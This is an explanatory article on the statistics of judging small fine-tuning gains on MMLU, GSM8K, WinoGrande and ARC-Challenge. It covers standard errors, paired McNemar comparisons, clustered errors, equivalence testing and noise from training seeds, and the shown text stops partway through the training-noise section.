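# When to trust a few-point fine-tuning gain on MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge

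## The four benchmarks and what a small gain claims

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it in a much shorter round on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as worked maths problems. In both rounds, the computer feeds in a text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. For example, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family with twenty passes through up to 7,500 school maths problems, then tested them on other problems.

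Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, alongside such a matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16 (the length of the narrow side A and B share), A and B together have about 131,000 entries, under 1% as many.

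Every such run fills one of the thin matrices with random starting values and shuffles the training examples. The training seed is the number that determines these random choices, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a slightly different model.

How large a gain looks depends on the baseline, which is whatever the new method is compared with. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic inputs that people can't read. Their smallest model, with the smallest training budget, scored 46.46 on MMLU. That is 0.67 points above the untuned model, 0.55 above the same model after LoRA on ordinary text, and 0.36 above another method for making synthetic data. On GSM8K, that other method scored higher than theirs.

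### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They gathered four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, mostly from practice exams on the internet. One item asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76. The paper gives 14,079 test questions, but the set that evaluators run is slightly smaller. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU*, an entry in a public bank of benchmark results, has 14,042 questions, of which 13,937 are distinct. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so one answer changes the subject's score by about one percentage point.

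Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) for the experiments above. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out the total, 72. The problems are not multiple choice, so blind guessing earns practically nothing. Cobbe and colleagues round the test set to 1,000 problems; Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives the exact figures, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

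*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) is designed to test common sense with sentences that people find trivial. Each has a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one pair, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so (blank) had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. Crowd workers wrote the sentences, and an algorithm removed those whose answers a simple classifier could predict from statistical patterns. People score 94%. The filtered set has 1,267 development (or validation) questions, meant for choosing settings, and 1,767 test questions. Because the test answers are not public, researchers report scores on the development questions, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. The correct answers there split evenly between the two options, so the chance score is 50%.

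ARC-Challenge is the hard part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected science questions from real school tests, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13. They tried to answer the questions with two simple programs, one using text search and the other using how often words occur together, and kept for the Challenge set only the questions that both programs got wrong. For example, they excluded a question about what a barometer measures because "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together on the web. They kept one about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking, because the answer is luster but "mineral" occurs more often with "hardness", one of the wrong options. The test split has 1,172 questions, each with three to five options and usually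 four.

| Benchmark | Questions in the usual split | Options | Chance score | One question is worth | One point is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | 0.007 points | 140 questions |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | none | about 0% | 0.076 points | 13 questions |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2 | 50% | 0.079 points | 13 questions |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 3 to 5 | about 25% | 0.085 points | 12 questions |

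These figures hold only when researchers run the whole split, and some do not. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used 96 questions from MMLU and 133 from WinoGrande. With 96 questions, each answer is worth more than a percentage point, so the number of questions is the first thing to check about any small gain.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues ended each MMLU prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. They counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, so this scoring method doesn't require the model to generate text.

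Evaluators can also compare the probabilities of the full option texts, which brings in a complication. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to lose to short ones whatever their content. The usual remedy is to take logarithms and divide by length. For an option of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

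The same model can have different accuracies on the same multiple-choice questions, depending on whether the scoring adjusts for the length of each option. A two-token option with token probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a total probability of 0.20, while a five-token option with probability 0.7 for every token has 0.17, so the short option scores higher on raw probability. Dividing each option's log-probability by its length gives −0.80 and −0.36, so the long option scores higher. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the length-normalised rule to its multiple-choice benchmarks, whereas *TempoBench* (2025) lists normalised accuracy for ARC-Challenge and plain accuracy for WinoGrande.

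The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program, the parser, extract the answer. GSM8K needs this because it has no options to compare. Its reference solutions end with four hash signs and the final number, and a parser can look for that format in the reply. A strict parser accepts only the prescribed format, while a flexible one searches more widely and might accept "she sold 72 clips", which the strict one would mark as an error. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both kinds for ARC-Challenge answers that come with long reasoning.

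A model's accuracy also depends on whether it can write out its working. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion weights to give only the final number, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Scores on written answers can also vary by chance. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable next token, but at higher temperatures it draws tokens at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so a second run over the same questions gives a somewhat different score.

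The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert said in a lecture that evaluations of fine-tuned models generally moved to written answers in about 2024 (Lambert, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*). This change has reached MMLU too, so an MMLU score of 66 in a recent paper may come from the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters or from answers parsed from its written reasoning.

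### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The strongest models have nearly saturated these tests. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% in December 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that by August 2026 developers had stopped reporting MMLU scores for models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

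*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score too close together to tell apart and the top score is near the highest that seems attainable. The paper measures how tightly the top five models' scores cluster on each of 60 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. By this measure, 29 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends on which models are compared. Stanford AIMS Lab, using scores from 150 mostly older and smaller models, marks MMLU as not saturated.

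Most fine-tuning research uses smaller models, and the four benchmarks are still in regular use there. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a test bed for variants of LoRA, includes WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, their smallest model scored 46% on both MMLU and GSM8K, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Their largest already scored 94.5% on GSM8K, so fine-tuning could add at most 72 correct answers, and some of those 72 problems have faulty answer keys.

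### An invented result, and what it needs

Suppose a paper proposes a new fine-tuning method. The authors train one small open model once with ordinary LoRA as the baseline and once with the new method, then score both versions on the usual splits. The scores in this table are invented.

| Benchmark | Baseline | New method | Gain in points | Net extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 | 66.0 | 1.0 | 140 |
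| GSM8K | 70.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 | 26 |
| WinoGrande | 80.0 | 81.5 | 1.5 | 19 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 23 |

Gains of this size are common, and many real ones are smaller. On their largest model, Zhang and colleagues beat the rival method by 0.61 points on MMLU, 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.68 on ARC-Challenge, where the difference is eight questions.

Equal gains in points may not reflect equal gains in skill, because models can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/m. On WinoGrande, which has two options, a score of 80.0 means the model knows 60% of the answers and 81.5 means it knows 63%, so the gain of 1.5 points represents 3 points of knowledge. On MMLU, the gain of 1 point represents about 1.3. Real models do not divide answers cleanly into known and guessed,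 but the direction of the effect is right, and it is one reason not to average the four gains into a single figure.

The GSM8K row shows only that one particular model solved 26 more of these 1,319 problems than another. The claim that the method is better at mathematical reasoning is much broader, and inferring it from the table requires accepting six premises.

1. The gap is not due to the particular questions or sampled answers. A different set of 1,319 problems of the same kind, or a second draw of answers at a temperature above zero, might have shrunk it to nothing. The standard error, the typical error of a measured difference, tells a reader how plausible that is.
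2. The gap is not due to one lucky training run. With other seeds the baseline might have scored 71.5 and the new method 71.
3. The gap is not due to choosing what to report. The authors may have run eight benchmarks and printed four, or saved ten checkpoints (copies of the model at different moments of training) and printed the best.
4. The authors measured both scores alike, with the same prompt, worked examples, parser, decoding settings, software and version of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, state that they kept prompts, worked examples, decoding parameters and scripts identical across methods.
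5. The baseline was tuned as well as the new method. If the authors tried thirty learning rates (the size of each training step) for their own method and one default value for LoRA, part of the gap measures their effort.
6. The score reflects the skill named. A model gains on GSM8K if its training data contained the test problems, or if it has merely learned to end its answers in the form that the parser expects, and in neither case has its arithmetic improved.

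Evidence for one of these premises does not support the others. A careful statistical analysis of results on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems will not detect that the baseline ran with a worse prompt, and matching the prompts does not rule out an unlucky seed. If a premise fails, the gain has another possible explanation and is little evidence for or against the method.

Gains on all four benchmarks could still be luck. If the method did nothing and the four gaps were independent, all four would be positive about one time in sixteen. But the gaps are not independent, because the same two trained models produced all eight scores. If the baseline's single run happened to turn out badly, that could have lowered all four of its scores.

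## Noise from the questions and the sampled answers

The gap between two models' GSM8K scores depends partly on which problems happen to be in the test (question-sampling noise). If the models sample their answers at a temperature above zero, the gap also depends on which answers they draw (decoding noise). Both kinds of noise are present when comparing a single pair of trained models. Training the pair again with another seed adds further variation, which can't be measured from the first pair's answers.

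### How the two noises add

Let q be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, so that an easy question might have q = 0.95 and a hard one q = 0.2. The model's accuracy p is the average of q over the whole population of possible questions. Suppose an evaluator draws one question at random, samples one answer, and records s = 1 if the answer is right and s = 0 if it is wrong. The variance of s (the square of its standard deviation) then has two parts, by the law of total variance:

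Var(s) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the question-sampling part, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. E[q(1 − q)] is the decoding part, the average over questions of the variance of a single answer that is right with probability q.

The two parts always add up to p(1 − p), because Var(q) equals E[q²] − p², the decoding part equals p − E[q²], and E[q²] cancels. A model with 70% accuracy therefore has a total variance of 0.21 whether it solves the same 70% of problems every time or solves each problem 70% of the time. The split between the two parts matters because evaluators can shrink the decoding part without writing new questions. Sampling K answers to each question and averaging the results divides that part by K.

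*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which q, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance from the choice of questions is then 1/12, and the variance from sampling one answer per question is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one removes a third of the total variance, four answers remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

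Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to reduce noise with less computation. On a true/false question, a model with probability q = 0.6 of answering correctly becomes certain to be right, and a model with q = 0.4 becomes certain to be wrong. In his example, the variance from decoding disappears, but the variance from the questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total for one answer before the change. The evaluator can also no longer reduce the noise by averaging several answers to each question. Accuracy can change too. If q is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. For tests like MMLU, where the answer is one letter, Miller suggests recording the probability that the model gives the correct letter, which removes the decoding noise without changing the temperature. Counting only the most probable letter, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, is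 equivalent to temperature zero, so all the noise in such a score comes from the questions.

### The standard error of each gain

The average over N independently drawn questions has 1/N of the variance of a single question. The standard error of an accuracy is therefore

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The baseline's standard error on GSM8K is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,319) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 67.5 to 72.5, and includes the new method's score of 72.0.

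For the gap between two independent scores, the variances add:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives z. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because two equally accurate models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time.

| Benchmark | Gain | SE of baseline | SE of new method | SE of gain | z | 95% interval for the gain |
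|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.8 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 1.1 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 1.0 | −1.6 to 4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.0 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.68 | 1.2 | −1.3 to 5.3 |

None of the four gains is significant on this calculation. However, the calculation treats the two scores as if the models had answered different questions, when they answered the same ones.

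### Comparing the models question by question

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, *w2d error bars*, show how much this can matter. Suppose one model's error is lower than another's by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases. The cases may differ so much in difficulty that each model's own error bar is wider than 0.1, and the two bars overlap. Yet nobody would doubt which model is better. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question, so the difficulty that both models face cancels out:

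Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and a larger covariance leaves less noise in the gap.

When answers are scored right or wrong, a question counts as won if only the new method gets it right, and lost if only the baseline does. Questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap. If neither model is better, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test computes the p-value, which is the probability that fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the real count. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96.

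An appendix to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example with 20 problems, 8 won and 1 lost. Nine coins can fall in 512 ways. Only 10 of those give at least eight heads and another 10 at least eight tails, so p = 20/512 = 0.04. With many disagreements a simple approximation works:

z = (won − lost) / √(won + lost)

The strength of the evidence depends on more than the net gain. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in the *Eval-Arena* documentation that ten wins with no losses are stronger evidence than 55 wins with 45 losses, although the net gain is ten in both cases. The p-values are 0.002 and about 0.37, respectively.

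In the invented example, the new method solved 26 more GSM8K problems than the baseline. Here are two ways that could have happened.

| | Won | Lost | Net | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that agree more | 96 | 70 | 26 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Models that agree less | 146 | 120 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.11 |

The gain is significant only in the first row, and barely. Counting coin tosses exactly instead of using the approximation gives p = 0.052 for that row, just above the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports an observed gap on HellaSwag where the two methods also disagree, with p = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact count. Evidence this close to the threshold is weak whichever p-value a paper reports.

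A paper that reports only 70.0 and 72.0 is consistent with both rows, and with anything from 26 disagreements to more than 700. Papers should therefore release a list of which questions each model got right, a tiny file that lets other people redo the analysis. Kotawala could do so because the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had released such lists. He compared five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. These are some of the pairs whose scores were within two points of each other.

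| Benchmark | Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap | Won | Lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 81 | 63 | 0.13 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | 1.9 | 100 | 78 | 0.10 |
| WinoGrande | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | 1.3 | 98 | 81 | 0.20 |
| WinoGrande | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.3 | 119 | 103 | 0.28 |

These gaps are about the size of the invented gains, and none is significant even with pairing.

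### How much noise to expect between two models

When a paper does not release per-question results, a reader can still estimate the paired noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang works at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and calls the method all-pairs comparison: take every pair of models with results on a benchmark and compute the paired standard error for each. The noise turned out to depend mostly on the benchmark and the accuracy, and little on which two models were in the pair. The paired variance was close to the variance of one model alone:

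Var(s_A − s_B) ≈ p(1 − p)

This is half the value given by the formula for independent scores, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models.

Wang explains the rule with a simplified case in which two models have the same q on every question, and q is near 0 or 1 for most questions (formally, q follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p). The question part of the paired variance is then zero. The decoding part is 2E[q(1 − q)], because both models' answers vary, and for this distribution it equals p(1 − p).

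Applied to the example, the rule divides each gain by the baseline's own standard error.

| Benchmark | Gain | SE of gain by Wang's rule | z | Gain needed for z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.0 | 1.21 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Only the MMLU gain passes. Measurements on real models agree with the last column. Across the model pairs in *Eval-Arena*, the smallest significant gap on MMLU was 0.9 points and the largest non-significant gap was 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest significant gap was 2.3. On GSM8K, some gaps of 1.5 were significant and some of 2.6 were not, so a gain of 2.0 may or may not be significant. *Eval-Arena* did not include WinoGrande.

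The rule does not hold for models close to the chance score on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. These models are mostly guessing, and their guesses are nearly independent, so the noise is closer to the larger figure for independent scores. Wang also did not correct the measurements for related questions.

Wang also finds that in paired comparisons, noise from sampling answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question helps a great deal. He illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for a model with 50% accuracy.

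| Comparison | SE of the gap, in points | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Independent, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the detectable gap from 11 points to 8. Together they lower it to between 2 and 4, because pairing cancels most of the question noise and averaging removes most of the decoding noise. The same approach would work for GSM8K answers sampled at a temperature above zero. Averaging would not help on MMLU scored by the most probable letter, because that scoring has no decoding noise.

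A comparison between two models fine-tuned from one base may be less noisy than Wang's rule predicts. The models start with identical weights, and a short round of training changes their answers to relatively few questions. In Kotawala's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model have a correlation of 0.74 on ARC-Challenge. They disagree on 144 questions, while Wang's rule predicts about 283. Wang's own evidence comes from two models trained onward from one checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from decoding. With one answer per task, the gap between the models had z = 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

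For the invented gains, the approximation for McNemar's test gives the largest number of disagreements at which each would still be significant.

| Benchmark | Net extra right answers | Significant if the models disagree on fewer than | Disagreements predicted by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 140 | 5,100 | 3,190 |
| GSM8K | 26 | 176 | 277 |
| WinoGrande | 19 | 94 | 203 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23 | 138 | 201 |

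If the two fine-tuned models disagreed on 144 ARC-Challenge questions, as the Llama pair did, the gain of 2 points would just miss significance, with p of about 0.055. The GSM8K gain would be significant if they disagreed on fewer than about 13% of the problems. Both levels of disagreement are plausible for two models from one base. This is another reason to publish the per-question results, since the evidence for the method may be stronger than reported.

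Averaging can make results harder to interpret, as Wang also describes. With enough answers per question, an evaluator can show a significant difference between 60% and 61% even if it is too small to matter. Averaging can also reward consistency alone. Suppose one model answers every problem correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. If each model instead answers many times and submits its most common answer, both reach 100%. A fine-tuning method that only makes a model's answers less varied can therefore raise its average GSM8K score without letting it solve any more problems by voting.

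### Related questions and small subsets

Every formula so far holds only if the questions are independent draws. Questions that share a passage or a template are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. Miller's five recommendations are to report a standard error with every score, use clustered standard errors for related questions like these, reduce decoding noise by averaging answers or using token probabilities, test paired differences when comparing models, and calculate before an evaluation whether it has enough questions to detect the gap of interest.

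The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same group:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When results within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the standard error stays about the same, but when results rise and fall together, the term is large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 without the correction. On MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one.

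School maths problems show the same effect when they come from templates. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly scored a small maths model on samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of GSM8K problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A test on 1,000 variants of 100 problems therefore provides far less evidence than a test on 1,000 separate problems.

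MMLU's natural groups are its 57 subjects. The usual measure of their effect is the factor by which the variance grows:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which says how alike the results in a group are. Even a tiny ρ matters when groups are large. Kotawala measured it on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with 14 subjects and about 860 questions in each, for nine pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking. One model was ahead of the next by 6.6 points, and about 430 questions would have been enough to detect that gap if they were independent. Much of the lead came from particular subjects, however, with ρ = 0.036. After the correction, the comparison needed about 13,600 questions, more than the 12,032 that MMLU-Pro has.

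MMLU averages about 246 questions per subject, so the gain in the example would not be significant if ρ were above about 0.0025. Four of Kotawala's nine pairs had a higher ρ. The significance of the only gain that passed under Wang's rule therefore depends on how evenly the gain is spread over the subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially from one MMLU subject to another.

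This correction applies when a paper uses MMLU to support a claim about knowledge in general, because a different list of subjects might have given a different gap. It is not needed when a claim concerns only the 57 MMLU subjects, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them deliberately and they are not a random sample from a larger set.

Miller's intervals are also less reliable when there are few questions, because they rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested them by simulating evaluations in which the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The method fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions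 correctly gets a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals, which start from a neutral assumption about the accuracy and update it with the results. For comparing two models on the same small set of questions, they recommend a paired Bayesian calculation. They accept that the ordinary method works with thousands of questions, so their criticism hardly applies to a full run of GSM8K, but it does apply to MMLU results broken down by subject. A subject with 100 questions and 65% accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points, so by Wang's rule a gain must exceed 9 points to be significant.

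### Which questions the claim is about

Standard errors of this kind assume that someone drew the benchmark's questions at random from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Nobody drew them that way. MMLU consists of questions its makers found online, and WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge leave out questions that simple programs could answer.

If a claim concerns only these 1,319 problems, and each model gives the same answers every time, the new method's 2-point gain has no uncertainty. Kotawala concedes that no hypothesis test is needed in that case. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance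 on all questions similar to those in the benchmark.

Benchmark accuracy has only decoding noise, which enough repeated answers can shrink almost to zero. Generalized accuracy also has question-sampling noise, so its intervals are wider. NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the publication, that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Some papers run an evaluation five times and report the spread of the scores, which measures only the noise in benchmark accuracy.

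Papers on fine-tuning almost always need generalized accuracy. A claim that a method improves mathematical reasoning, for example, is about problems beyond the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set. We can define the population as the questions that the same writers, sources and filters would have produced on another occasion. This makes the standard error meaningful, but only for that narrow population. A confidence interval for GSM8K doesn't measure how much a gain would shrink on longer problems or on problems from another country's schools.

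McNemar's test can also be interpreted without assuming that the questions come from a larger population. It holds the questions fixed and compares the wins and losses, on those where the models disagree, with fair coin tosses. Wang shows that this calculation gives nearly the same answer as one that resamples the questions. A researcher who rejects the idea of a larger population therefore still has to show why a split of 146 to 120 is more than luck.

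### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A test can miss a real gain. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For the usual 5% threshold, 80% power and a true gap δ, it comes to

N = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the paired variance for one question and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With V = 1/9, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Halving the gap to 1.5 points takes four times as many.

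N is fixed for the four benchmarks, so the formula gives the smallest true gain that a test would detect 80% of the time. With Wang's rule for V, that gain is 1.1 points on MMLU, 3.5 on GSM8K, 3.1 on WinoGrande and 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. If a new method were truly 2 points better on GSM8K, a single evaluation would find a significant gain only about 35% of the time. Kotawala applied the same 80% standard to 40 comparisons on four benchmarks. All seven gaps of 2 points or less fell short of it, as did four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap met it. He adds that falling short does not show that two models are equal.

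A non-significant result on GSM8K is weak evidence against a method. *Judging the Judges* (2026), an evaluation of ways to reduce bias in AI graders, cautions that a non-significant difference in its tests means "no evidence of effect at n=400", not that there is no effect.

The distinction matters most when a paper claims that nothing changed. Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests often want to claim that the training did not reduce its general ability, and MMLU is a common test of this. Suppose the score goes from 65.0 to 64.5 on a subset of 400 questions. By Wang's rule the standard error is 2.4 points, so the drop is far from significant. But the 90% interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The test would usually have missed a true loss of 4 points, and using fewer questions would have made "no significant difference" even easier to obtain.

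An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that nothing changed. The researchers state a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, such as 1 point. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than it. If both succeed at the 5% level, the scores count as equivalent within that margin. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. When only a loss would matter, as with safety training, it is enough to check that the lower end of the interval is above −1.

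Here is how it works on all 14,042 MMLU questions, with a drop from 65.0 to 64.6.

| Models disagree on | SE of the drop | z | 90% interval | Loss of more than 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,190 questions (Wang's rule) | 0.40 | −1.0 | −1.1 to +0.3 | no |
| 702 questions (5% of the test) | 0.19 | −2.1 | −0.7 to −0.1 | yes |

With 3,190 disagreements, the drop is not significant, but the test cannot rule out a loss of more than a point. With 702, the drop is significant, so the training probably reduced accuracy, but almost certainly by less than a point. Reporting only significance would make the second case look worse, even though it has stronger evidence that the loss is small.

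A researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen an interval from −1.1 to +0.3 can make the test succeed by choosing 1.5. The margin should also reflect what a loss would mean when the model is used. An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. If accuracy in a subject with 100 questions fell from 65% to 45%, the total MMLU score would fall by only 0.14 points.

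## Noise from the training run

A claim that a fine-tuning method works is about the method, but a benchmark scores one model trained with it. The tests in the previous section can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that two new models trained with the same methods would rank in the same order. Checking that requires training more models.

### What a seed controls

In a LoRA run, the training seed can determine more than the starting values and the order of the examples. If the recipe uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, the seed chooses those parts. If the recipe trains on a random sample of a larger dataset, the seed may also choose the sample. Chance also enters when the model writes its own training data. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only a list of topics and has it sample its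 own questions and answers, so two runs can train on different problems. Small differences early in a run can grow, because each update starts from the weights the previous one left.

Fixing the seed alone doesn't make a run repeatable. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Because it rounds after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Deterministic routines avoid this, but they are slower and many researchers leave them off.

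Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, measured how much noise remains when the seed is fixed. AQLoRA is a variant of QLoRA (LoRA with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits) that leaves a fifth of the layers uncompressed to make training faster. Islam fine-tuned phi-1.5, a 1.4-billion-weight model, and averaged its accuracy over eight commonsense and science tests, including WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. This average had a standard deviation of 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds and 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed. Fixing the seed did not visibly reduce the noise, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

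Other set-ups are more repeatable. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) retrained one model at the same seed and got identical probabilities on every test item, though they warn that reruns are not guaranteed to match. Fixing one seed for every method therefore makes, at best, one draw of the training-run noise reproducible, and does not remove that noise.

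### Why one error bar cannot cover both kinds of noise

The score of one trained model on one set of questions has four parts:

score = μ + run + questions + remainder

Here μ is the recipe's average accuracy over all seeds and all similar questions. The run term is how much better or worse this model is than the recipe's average. The questions term is how much easier or harder this question set is than usual, and the remainder is this model's luck on these questions.

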